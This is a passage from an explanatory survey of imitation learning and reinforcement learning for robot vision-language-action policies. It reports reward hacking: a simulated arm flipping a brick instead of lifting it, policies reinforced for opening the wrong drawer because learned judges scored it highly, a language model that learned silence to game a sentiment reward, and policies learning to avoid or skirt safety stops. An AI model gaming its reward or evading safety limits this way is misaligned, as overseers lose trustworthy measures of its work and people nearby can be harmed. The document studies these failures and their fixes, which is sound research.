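A plain imitator may also be a weak safeguard if engineers later add a reward. They often penalize the new policy for moving away from the imitator, hoping it will avoid anything the demonstrator wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail. In an unfamiliar situation, even an ideal imitator can't rule out every action its demonstrator would never take, so it gives those actions some probability. RL can then make them common without a large penalty. More demonstrations help very slowly, because new situations keep arising. In a test on a language model, the results were bad but not catastrophic.

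### How scores get back in

Even a laboratory that trains only by cloning uses scores to choose its data, as Google did with RT-1. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), researchers recorded demonstrations of stacking simulated blocks and rejected more than half because the tower fell when they released a block. Keeping only successes is a simple form of reward, as the mathematics of filtering showed. Skalse and colleagues count any search that tends toward a higher proxy score as optimization, so step 2 of the safety argument doesn't fully hold for filtered data.

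However, a single filter can increase a behavior's share of the data only by a limited factor. If the filter keeps 62% of the attempts, that factor is at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6. When the attempts are human demonstrations, filtering can't introduce an exploit that no person carried out.

Filtering the robot's own attempts is riskier because the robot can stumble on an exploit. Suppose a clone flips the brick in one attempt out of 1,000, and a faulty success detector accepts every flip but only 60% of the robot's genuine attempts to lift the brick. Each round of filtering and retraining multiplies the odds of a flip by 1/0.6, assuming a perfect learner, so flips make up about 0.17% of attempts after one round and more than half after 14. The exploit spreads more slowly if the robot is already good at the task. If 95% of genuine attempts passed, flips would take 135 rounds to exceed half.

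RoboCat's team ran only one such round. RL can apply thousands of updates, each building on the last, and it often tries unusual actions on purpose, so it has no fixed limit on how common an exploit can become. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and others in which the true reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola, as training on a proxy moved a policy away from its starting point. One round of filtering keeps the policy fairly close to where it started.

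Engineers also use scores to choose which version of a policy to put on the robot. Suppose they train eight versions that all succeed 80% of the time, and test each one 30 times. By luck, the best will typically succeed in about 27 attempts, or 90%. That score overstates how good the policy is, even though the robot hasn't cheated. Selection can also favor a real exploit, but only if one of the versions already has it. If one training run in 1,000 produced such a version, choosing the best of eight would select one at most 0.8% of the time.

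Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some useful proxies are unhackable. A benchmark could therefore be safe for choosing among eight versions even if RL could exploit it. But a laboratory can't learn from the proof whether its own benchmark is one of the safe ones. Engineers who adjust their data and networks for years to raise the same score are also searching slowly, and the optimization pressure on that score accumulates.

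### Copying a person's exploit

Cloning doesn't prevent reward hacking if people demonstrate the exploit themselves. Suppose a laboratory wants a robot to wipe a whole table, but it filters the demonstrations using a camera that sees only half the table. A few operators notice and wipe only that half. If one recording in ten shows this shortcut, and all of those pass the check but only 60% of the others do, the shortcut makes up about 16% of the filtered data. A robot that clones this data leaves half the table dirty about one time in six.

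People do game scores this way. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. Teleoperators paid for each accepted recording would have a similar motive, although it's unclear how often they take such shortcuts.

A laboratory is more likely to catch a shortcut that comes from human demonstrators than one that RL discovers. Recordings of half-wiped tables exist before training begins, so a reviewer with a wider view can find and delete them. An exploit that RL discovers isn't in any demonstration, so engineers can see it only once the robot starts using it.

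## What safety problems does imitation keep or add?

A robot can be dangerous without exploiting a reward. The cloning loss doesn't account for why people acted as they did or how much harm a mistake would cause. A clone can therefore have a very low loss and still respond to the wrong cue, or take no more care around a wine glass than a sponge.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A network that learns by imitation can mistake something that merely accompanied an action for its cause, an error called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings showing both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is on in nearly every image in which the driver is braking, so the network can predict braking from the light alone. This rule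 is useless when the network drives, because the light comes on only after the car brakes, and the car brakes only if the light is on. If engineers cover the dashboard in the recordings, the same network has to learn from another clue, such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

This problem barely raises the cloning loss. Suppose 1,000 images contain ten stops, and the light lags one image behind the pedal. The rule "brake when the light is on" is then wrong only at the start and end of each stop, so it agrees with the driver in 98% of images. But a car that follows the rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

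Covering the dashboard helps because each extra input lets the network learn more rules that fit the recordings, including bad ones. In causal terms, cloning learns p(A | X), the probability of the driver's action A given what is visible, X. A reliable policy needs p(A | do(X)), the probability of A if someone had set X by hand. For example, switching on the brake light by hand wouldn't make a driver brake. The difference matters once the clone is driving, because its own actions then determine whether the light is on.

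To test this, de Haan and colleagues cloned experts in five simulated tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill, hopping on one leg, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One clone received the usual input. The other also received the expert's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. Both clones had the same network design, learned from the same demonstrations, and predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the first clone's score approached the expert's, but the second needed many more to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the second clone played worse than the first even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

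They also point to results by Wang and others, who cloned driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone given the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one without it. But it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other clone, although both numbers varied a lot.

### Repeating the last action

A clone is especially likely to rely on the previous action because people rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver waiting at a red light. A clone that always repeats the last action is wrong only once in the recording, when the light turns green, but if it were driving, it would wait at the light forever.

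The team looked for this habit in six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. For all six, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. The prediction error was about a third of the expert's for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, and about a fortieth for a simulated humanoid. More repetitive clones tended to score worse. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving, and a walking robot fell over because it kept its knee straight when it should have bent it. Hiding the previous actions from a clone doesn't necessarily help, because it can often work them out from the last few images, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021).

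Newer policies still have trouble using past information, though in a different way. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that older networks, which output a single best guess, depended on their previous actions more than the demonstrators did, while diffusion policies depended on them too little. In *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password while keeping track of how many buttons it had pressed. It succeeded 56% of the time. The team then trained the network to report that count as well. It got better at counting in expert recordings, but in its own attempts its counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell to 19%. The researchers blame the demonstrations, which contained too few corrections to prepare the network for what happens after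 a mistake.

A VLA can also learn to associate a word in its instructions with a position instead of the object it describes. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged familiar scenes so that objects of a given color were no longer in their usual positions. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly 100% of the time when the instruction named a position, but only 5% of the time when it named a color, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The robot moved down when the instruction included the word "red", wherever the red object was.

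### A robot that kept pressing

A real robot that relies on the wrong signal can press too hard. In *How Force Enters Matters*, Lee (2026) trained a VLA to lift cases of battery cells with a suction cup. The cells tolerate at most 15 newtons (N) of force, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram object. The camera couldn't show the last few millimeters before contact, so the robot had to stop when it felt the case. A script produced the 100 demonstrations, and in each one the arm pressed down and then backed off.

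The clone received the force readings but in all three attempts kept pressing until a separate safety system halted it, at 15.4 to 18.7 N. Simulated tests suggest it had learned to stop based more on the suction cup's seal than on the force. It stopped normally when a sensor signaled that the cup had sealed, but without that signal it was still descending at the end of two of six tests.

Lee fixed this without a reward or new demonstrations. The robot computed a few numbers from the same sensor readings, such as whether there was contact and how hard the cup was pressing, and used them to adjust the network's internal signals. These numbers were the only way the force readings could affect the network. The new policy picked up the case in all nine attempts, with a median peak force of 2.5 N, though one attempt reached 14.5 N. This was a small test on one robot. In Lee's offline comparison,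 the two kinds of policy predicted the demonstrated movements equally well, to within about a millimeter per step, so nobody could have predicted from their imitation error that one of them would press too hard.

### Two mistakes with the same loss

Even a clone that relies on the right inputs doesn't learn which mistakes are dangerous. Suppose teleoperators always set a cup down on the same spot on a shelf. The shelf is empty to the left of that spot, but there is a wine glass to the right, which the cup will knock over if it lands more than 2 centimeters too far right. One clone puts the cup 3 centimeters too far left, and another puts it 3 centimeters too far right. If the loss is the squared distance from the demonstrated position, both clones have a loss of 3² = 9, even though only the second breaks the glass.

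A loss of this kind can even discourage caution. Suppose the cup lands 3 centimeters to the left or right of where the robot aims, with equal probability.

| Where the robot aims | Where the cup lands | Average squared error | Breaks the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the teleoperators' spot | 3 cm left or 3 cm right | 9 | Half the time |
| 1.5 cm to the left of it | 4.5 cm left or 1.5 cm right | 11.25 | Never |

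Cloning favors the first policy. If breaking the glass added a penalty of 10, the first policy's total would be 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 14 and the second's would be 11.25, so training would favor the second. The teleoperators left no extra room because their placement was accurate, so the demonstrations don't show how much room a less accurate robot needs.

Demonstrations contain some information about danger. If people keep well away from glasses, a clone will tend to as well, so Humanoid slightly overstates the problem when it says that a model that copies demonstrations "never learns the cost of failure". But the clone learns only as much caution as people happened to show, and it can't distinguish a precaution that prevents a scratch from one that prevents an injury.

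An imitation policy also learns its demonstrators' carelessness. If teleoperators slam a bottle onto the shelf in 10% of demonstrations, a perfect clone slams it 10% of the time. Keeping only successful demonstrations doesn't help, because a slammed bottle still ends up on the shelf and counts as a success. Humanoid says it doesn't want to copy demonstrations that use excessive force. A laboratory could use force readings to remove them, but it would first have to decide how much force is too much.

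### How often do cloned VLAs break safety rules?

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked how VLAs behaved while doing their tasks. It added eight safety rules to two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks). For example, contact forces had to stay below 200 N, objects that weren't part of the task could move no more than 5 millimeters, and the robot could tilt a carried object no more than 15 degrees. The rules applied only where they made sense, so a robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

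Of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO, 16 had learned by imitation and two had additional RL. The table shows some of them.

| Policy | Training | Task success | Attempts with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | Imitation | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| π0.5 | Imitation | 96.6% | 77.6% |
| VLA-Adapter | Imitation | 97.6% | 82.0% |
| MolmoAct2 | Imitation | 97.9% | 80.9% |
| π-RL-130 | With RL | 93.0% | 76.4% |
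| RIPT-VLA-7B | With RL | 97.1% | 78.2% |

Fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time but broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of attempts. The two policies that used RL were no safer than the rest. That is unsurprising if their reward, like the benchmark's score, depended on completing the task.

In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke a rule. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of the nine policies tested, 81.9%, but only 50.1% of its attempts were free of violations. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule. The task may require contact that the rules forbid, although shared faults in the demonstrations could also explain this.

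Not all of these violations are dangerous. For example, nudging a salt shaker 6 millimeters counts as a violation. The simulator also measures brief impacts imprecisely. The exact rates depend on the limits the team chose, though moderate changes to them mostly preserved the policies' ranking. In a small test on a real robot arm, 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe.

### Training with a cost

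Engineers can supply the missing information by giving unsafe actions a cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this for a simulated robot that moves around homes and picks things up. They filled the homes with hazards, such as narrow corners, fragile objects standing close together, a knife on the edge of a table and a lit stove. Each violation cost 1. Starting from a policy trained by imitation, they used RL to solve

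maximize J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ b

where b is the limit on the expected total cost. In practice, training maximizes J_reward − λ · J_cost and adjusts λ as it goes, so that safety counts for more while the robot is over the limit. In the team's tests, this gave a better balance of success and safety than any fixed λ.

The table compares the result with the original imitation policy and with FLaRe, which adds RL with a reward only for the task. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average cost per attempt.

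| Task | Imitation only | Task reward (FLaRe) | Task reward and cost limit (SafeVLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0%, 13.5 | 82.2%, 12.4 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86.0%, 10.3 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 14.0%, 14.0 | 60.5%, 43.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA's headline result is an 83.58% reduction in cost relative to FLaRe. Compared with the imitation policy, cost fell by 86%, 96% and 42% on the three tasks, and success rose on all three.

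On the fetching task, RL with only a task reward tripled the imitation policy's safety cost. This may be partly because the imitation policy usually failed, so it had fewer chances to knock things over while picking them up. But imitation wasn't reliably safer, since two other imitation policies with different vision networks had costs of 32.4 and 41.4 on the same task. When given instructions they couldn't carry out, FLaRe had an average cost of 71.7, the imitation policy 14.6 and SafeVLA 2.2.

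The cost signal covers only what its designers think to include. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simple rooms without the special hazards, the safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0. Their evidence comes from simulation, apart from a demonstration on a real two-armed robot. A limit on average cost also permits some violations. *ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses this by training the robot to put recovery ahead of the task whenever it nears an unsafe situation, and reports 57% lower costs on average.

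Researchers can also teach a policy safety through comparisons. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful attempts by π0.5, each pairing a safe attempt with an unsafe one, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. On one set of tabletop tasks, the share of attempts without violations rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. This method needs no numerical reward during training, but it still needs safety rules to determine which attempt was better.

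### Making a clone safer without a reward

Defenders of imitation can reply that these are problems with the data and the network, which engineers can fix. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends looking for the causes of imitation failures in data coverage and training choices rather than in supervised learning itself. Lee's suction robot supports this view, as does work by Sobol Mark and colleagues. They improved their robots' use of memory by showing the policy only a few important past images, such as one from the moment the robot pressed a button. On real tasks, success rates were 70% higher than with the best alternative.

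Human corrections can break a false association. If a driver takes over when the cloned car fails to stop, the new recordings show someone braking while the light is still off. To test a related remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could ignore any combination of its inputs, then asked an expert what to do in selected situations to find out which inputs to ignore. This worked for the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, but not for the Atari games. Trying out different combinations and comparing their total rewards worked better, including on Atari. According to the team, this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for the real reward.

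Demonstrating the safe behavior isn't always enough. Lee's first policy pressed on even after 100 examples of backing off. *Ctrl-F* (2026) trained a humanoid to control how hard it pushes and lifts. On four of five tasks, a policy trained only by imitation did only slightly better than one with no force commands. On the fifth, it matched the full method, which combined imitation and RL. RL without imitation was also unreliable. A person can correct a robot only after it has started to go wrong, which is acceptable with a cup but not with a stove or a child's hand.

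Hard limits outside the policy don't depend on what the policy has learned. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a program that monitors a VLA and moves the robot back when the risk is too high, without retraining the VLA. Across 24 simulated tasks, hazards involving the robot's body fell from 22.9% to 5.7% of attempts with one VLA and from 8.3% to 3.6% with π0.5, and success rates hardly changed. In a separate comparison, using the program led to fewer hazards and more successes than a baseline trained with RL. *SafeLoop* and *SafeVLA* count different hazards, so their results don't show which approach is safer overall.

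An engineer has to decide what counts as dangerous for an external limit, just as for a cost function. The policy doesn't train against the limit, so training doesn't push it to find gaps, but it doesn't learn from the limit either. Lee's safety system stopped the suction robot in every attempt, but only after the force had passed 15 N, and the robot never picked up the case.

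## When reward comes back, how much of the safety advantage survives?

Cloning never makes a behavior more common just because it scores well. That protection ends when a cloned robot practices with a reward, because training then favors whatever raises the score. Engineers try to limit this risk by keeping the reward simple, keeping the robot's behavior close to what it learned by imitation, and choosing carefully who or what judges its attempts. All of these help, but in the clearest measurements so far, robots became more likely to handle the wrong object even as their success rate rose.

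### Rewarding only the outcome

Humanoid rewards its robots for completing the task and subtracts a little for errors that are easy to detect, such as a failed grasp. It adds nothing for speed, since discounting already makes an early success worth more than a late one. It also doesn't reward intermediate steps, such as moving closer to the object. Humanoid says engineers would have to tune those rewards for each task, and some would depend on information that a real robot lacks, such as the object's exact position. It also says that when a reward has many interacting terms, the policy "often finds non-obvious ways to exploit shaping". The simulated arm that flipped a brick instead of lifting it had exploited a reward of this kind.

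A reward given only for success can still encourage the wrong behavior if faster successes earn more. The Zioneer Robot Team (2026), in *Z-1*, used RL to improve π0.5 on simulated kitchen tasks, with a score for each success that shrank the longer the robot took. The method compares each attempt's score with the average of a group. If four attempts all succeed and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.75, so training would discourage the two slower ones. The team warns that this can make a robot hurry at the expense of reliability. When every attempt in a group succeeds, it therefore subtracts the lowest score instead of the average. The four attempts then count as 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so training discourages none of them.

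### An arm that drifted

A simple reward also leaves a lot of the robot's behavior unsupervised. Humanoid's policy plans two seconds of movement, but the robot normally carries out only the first 0.2 seconds before switching to a new plan. The robot keeps moving while the network computes the new plan, so the network takes as input the part of the old plan that the robot will carry out in the meantime. During cloning, the network learned to copy this part into the start of the new plan and continue smoothly from there.

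RL rewarded only the movements that the robot carried out from each plan, which never included the copied stretch. The policy stopped copying that stretch faithfully, and its transitions became less smooth in ways that raised short-term reward. Each plan supplied part of the input for the next, so the errors grew. Joints not used in the task, such as those of an idle arm or the torso, slowly drifted out of position. Then the robot's movements began to oscillate, and training eventually broke down.

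Part of this was reward hacking. According to Humanoid, the policy gave up smooth motion, which the designers wanted, to get a higher score. The drift was more of a side effect that nothing in the reward prevented. It wasn't a successful exploit, because the idle arm's position earned no reward and the policy ended up oscillating.

A drifting arm can hit someone, whatever causes the drift. Cloning trains every joint at every moment, including joints that don't matter for the task, while an outcome reward lets any movement change if it doesn't affect the outcome. Humanoid stopped the drift by adding a term to the training loss that makes each new plan begin with the copied stretch, whether or not the attempt succeeds. This in effect restored a small part of the imitation training, but engineers had to notice the drift before they could correct it. Humanoid also lists reward hacking among the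 problems it has to deal with when training around the clock, but doesn't describe a case.

### A safety stop that teaches avoidance

A robot that learns by practice has to try new movements, and some of them damage it. At the company Humanoid, the robot's arms give way on unexpected contact, but only until a joint reaches the end of its range. After that, the force goes into the robot's structure. Humanoid therefore measures the force at the wrist and stops the robot as soon as the force passes a threshold. The robot then replays its recent commands in reverse to pull the arm away.

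The stop also ends the attempt, so the robot loses any reward it could still have earned. This works like a penalty in training, and Humanoid reports that the stop triggered less often as the training run went on. Lee's first suction policy, which learned only by cloning, triggered its safety stop in all three attempts and could not learn from those stops.

However, the penalty for a stop is only the reward the robot would otherwise have earned. Suppose careful attempts are worth 0.80 on average after discounting. Hurried ones are worth 0.84 when they aren't stopped, but 2% of them are stopped and earn nothing. Hurrying is therefore worth 0.98 × 0.84, or about 0.82, so training favors it despite the stops. If an attempt is going to fail anyway, a stop carries no penalty. A robot might also learn to push just below the threshold, or with a part of the arm that the wrist sensor doesn't cover.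 Humanoid reports neither problem, but both become possible once the policy trains against the limit. A separate penalty for each violation, as in *SafeVLA*, would at least let engineers decide how much safety is worth compared with speed.

### Staying close to the imitation policy

Engineers can also charge the robot for moving away from what it learned by imitation. If π₀ is the imitation policy and π is the new one, training maximizes

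average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π/π₀) over the actions the new policy takes. It is large when the new policy often does things that the old one hardly ever did, and β sets the price of doing so. The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(advantage / β)

where ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1.

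Suppose that in one of every 1,000 attempts, the imitation policy flips the brick instead of lifting it, and that a flawed reward makes the advantage of flipping 1 higher than that of lifting. The outcome depends heavily on β.

| β | exp(1/β) | New probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

At β = 0.1, the new policy has a divergence of about 6.4. The penalty is therefore 0.64, while the average reward rises by 0.96, so the exploit produces a net gain. At β = 0.5, the penalty for the same change would be 3.2, which is more than the reward gained.

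The formula applies equally to inventions and exploits. If the imitation policy wiggled a stuck plug once in 1,000 attempts, and wiggling had the same advantage, it would become common at the same value of β. No value of β allows the inventions while preventing the exploits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes this trade-off, in which a weak penalty lets the policy exploit flaws in the reward, while a strong one limits how good the policy can become unless the starting policy was already good.

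*RL Token* instead penalizes the squared distance from the VLA's proposal, again multiplied by β. Because the reward never exceeds 1, the penalty for any departure longer than 1/√β outweighs whatever reward it could gain, if the Q-function is accurate. This limits how far each block of commands can move from the proposal, but not how much harm it can do, since a few millimeters may be enough to crack a connector. Many small edits can also take the robot somewhere the VLA would never have gone. The paper presents the penalty as a way to refine promising movements, so judging it as a defense against exploits would be unfair.

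*Correlated Proxies* addresses the problem of accumulating edits by measuring closeness in the situations a policy reaches instead of in its individual actions. In its experiments, this could prevent reward hacking while still increasing the true reward.

RECAP limits change in another way. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy following RECAP's "positive" label is the earlier policy with each action reweighted by how likely it is to count as an improvement. That likelihood can't exceed 1, so if 40% of actions have the positive label, an action's share can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 in one round. The flip would go from 0.1% to at most 0.25%. With the stricter threshold for T-shirts, where about 10% of actions counted as positive, it could reach 1%. Further rounds, or exaggerating the label's effect at run time, could raise it more.

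*Z-1* uses no explicit penalty, and Humanoid's published training loss has none apart from the term for the copied stretch. Both limit how far the policy can move in one update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

### Why closeness to a clone may not be enough

Cohen and colleagues object in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty measures distance from a clone instead of from the humans it imitates. Suppose the teleoperators never flip the brick, but the clone gives flipping a probability of 0.001 because their demonstrations can't rule it out. Any use of the flip would make the robot's divergence from the teleoperators infinite, but flipping 96% of the time would make its divergence from the clone only 6.4.

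Better cloning does little to close this gap, because the cloning loss barely penalizes a network for giving a small probability to actions people never took.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a language model that played a teacher talking to a student. A separate program set the reward by scoring how positive the student's replies were. They capped the total divergence from the original model over the whole conversation, first at 10 and then at 20. With the cap at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored the empty reply as neutral, which reliably earned 0.5. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original teacher's better 89% of the time.

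Most of the divergence came at the beginning. After a few silent turns, the original model also gave more silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no divergence. A robot might have the same weakness if its policy takes its own recent movements as input, because cloned policies tend to repeat what they have just done. An odd movement would then add a lot of divergence when it started, but little as it continued.

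The experiment also shows why engineers should add up divergence over a whole attempt. A robot that makes ten decisions a second for five minutes makes 3,000 decisions, so even an allowance of 0.01 per decision permits a total divergence of 30, which is more than the silent teacher needed.

It is uncertain how far the objection applies to present robots. The theory concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and Cohen and colleagues write that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They don't recommend dropping the KL penalty, and they show that another common measure of distance behaves worse because it can favor the bad action even when the imitation is perfect. Their remedy is to measure closeness to a more cautious imitator, one that asks for help when its candidate models disagree. If that imitator gives an action zero probability, no finite limit on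 the KL divergence permits the action. No practical version of this imitator exists yet.

### Who decides whether the robot succeeded?

With an outcome reward, someone or something still has to judge the outcome of each attempt. RECAP and RL Token rely on people, who are slow and can be fooled by video but generally know what they asked the robot to do. Some laboratories want to replace these people with a *reward model*, a network that scores an attempt from the camera images and the instruction.

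Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested how accurate such judges are. They had 22 models score 2,831 recorded episodes from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion) and compared the results with scores that people had checked. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.665 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which is built for robotics, by 0.906. Accuracy varied a lot between robots and scenes, and RoboReward 8B was off by 1.394 on recordings from one two-armed robot.

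Public robot recordings contain few failures, so the team had to make some. They changed the instructions for successful episodes, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to put it on a shelf. They also cut videos short before the robot had finished. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

The team then let a real robot arm practice two tasks with different judges. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts.

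| Judge during practice | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A robot can therefore learn a good deal from a learned judge, but less than it can from a person. Some of these models are dated. FIND's newer judge made no mistakes on its test pairs, though the tasks were easy to judge.

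Average accuracy is also a poor guide to safety. A judge that is right about 99 attempts in 100 can still teach the wrong behavior if the robot can learn to repeat the one the judge gets wrong. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fit a nut onto a peg with a simulated arm, using a general vision-language model as the only judge. The judge often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward rose but the robot never completed the task.

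The team reduced such errors by having a second model rewrite the judge's instructions and checking each version against a few demonstrations. The search counted a false success as 100 times worse than a missed one, so the second model could score almost perfectly with instructions that made the judge reject everything. The team had to repeat the search from different starting points to avoid such instructions.

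### More successes and more wrong drawers

A similar problem has appeared in a VLA practicing on a real robot. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used RL to improve π0, an older model from Physical Intelligence, and compared two reward models. The smaller RoboReward model often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On one task, success rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer, the team's own reward model. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the robot went for the wrong object.

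Robometer had a related weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before RL, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts. In another 14%, it failed and pulled the upper drawer further out instead. Over five training runs with Robometer supplying the reward, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the middle drawer, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be chance. Training with RoboReward 8B led to much the same problem.

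The team also ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts per row.

| Reward during training in simulation | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with the other drawers put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

An engineer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer was working. If the true reward were the success rate, this wouldn't count as reward hacking under the threshold in *Correlated Proxies*, because the success rate went up. But opening the wrong drawer may be more dangerous than failing to open any, especially if the wrong drawer contains knives.

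The closeness formula explains why wrong-drawer failures spread even though they scored slightly lower than successes on average. They only had to score higher than the typical failure. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32. In most failures the robot achieved little, and these must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had the average score for its kind, the formula with β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. In training, successes reached about 27% and wrong-drawer failures about 25%.

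Keeping the robot closer to its starting policy would not have solved this. Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. A KL penalty works best against behavior that the imitation policy almost never shows, but this policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven, an error that RL could exploit.

Standard tests of the judge would not have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, barely better than chance. In related tests, Robometer scored 89% of wrong-drawer failures high enough to count as successes, but only 73% of real successes.

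Luo and colleagues propose a check that engineers can run before training. The engineers let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the outcomes, and see whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. The check was correct in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction in advance. In one block-stacking setup, the check indicated a problem, and training then raised the share of wrong blocks from 20% to 69%. The check needs far fewer attempts than training does, but it only covers kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

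They also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward. In the stacking setup, this eliminated the wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. A real robot can't easily reset part of a scene this way, so laboratories that practice on hardware would need a different fix.

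These rates come from small policies that the team trained in simulation and then tested on a robot. No published rate seems to exist for a VLA that learned to exploit its judge while practicing on a real robot. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey, notes that claims about a robot reward model's resistance to hacking come from the people who built it. It suggests scoring each policy again with judges that weren't used in its training. A real improvement should score well with all of them, so a high score from the training judge alone suggests that the policy has learned a trick. However, RoboReward and Robometer both rewarded the wrong drawer, so a panel of similar models could make the same mistake.

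### Practicing in imagined video

Robots can also practice in a *learned world model*, a network that predicts the camera images an action would produce. This avoids collisions and wear while the robot explores. But both the predicted images and the judge's scores can be wrong, and a policy may learn to exploit either kind of error. *WoVR* (2026) warns of this in imagined video, where errors build up over a long attempt. According to *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), world models have particular trouble with near misses, where a tiny error in a movement separates failure from success. The paper's remedy is to keep retraining the world model on the robot's latest attempts.

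In *RISE*, the VLA proposes a block of movements, one network generates images of what would result, and another scores them. Yang and colleagues predict at most two blocks in a row because the errors accumulate. The score measures progress, so the method can evaluate movements without predicting the whole task. On three real tasks, including packing a backpack and sorting bricks from a moving conveyor, it beat earlier methods by at least 35 percentage points.

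In *WISE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the robot imagines outcomes more selectively, only at moments that matter, such as when the gripper is about to touch something. It imagines each option twice and discards the results if the two versions rank the options too differently or their scores vary too much. The imagined images are used only to compare options, so the policy never trains on an action it took in an imagined scene. Another term in the loss keeps the policy close to a reference policy. Average success for π0 on five simulated tasks rose from 49.7% to 59.5%. On three of those tasks, selective imagination did 7.9 points better than imagining outcomes throughout, with about a fifth as many imagined moments. This is consistent with the idea that unreliable predictions do harm, but it doesn't show that the policy was exploiting them.

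*WoVR+* (2026) describes the reliability of this kind of training as still understudied. Tests on a real robot will usually expose a trick that works only in imagined video, because the robot fails the task. They are less likely to expose a mistake the judge would also make about real video, such as counting the wrong drawer as correct, unless someone records what the robot does when it fails.
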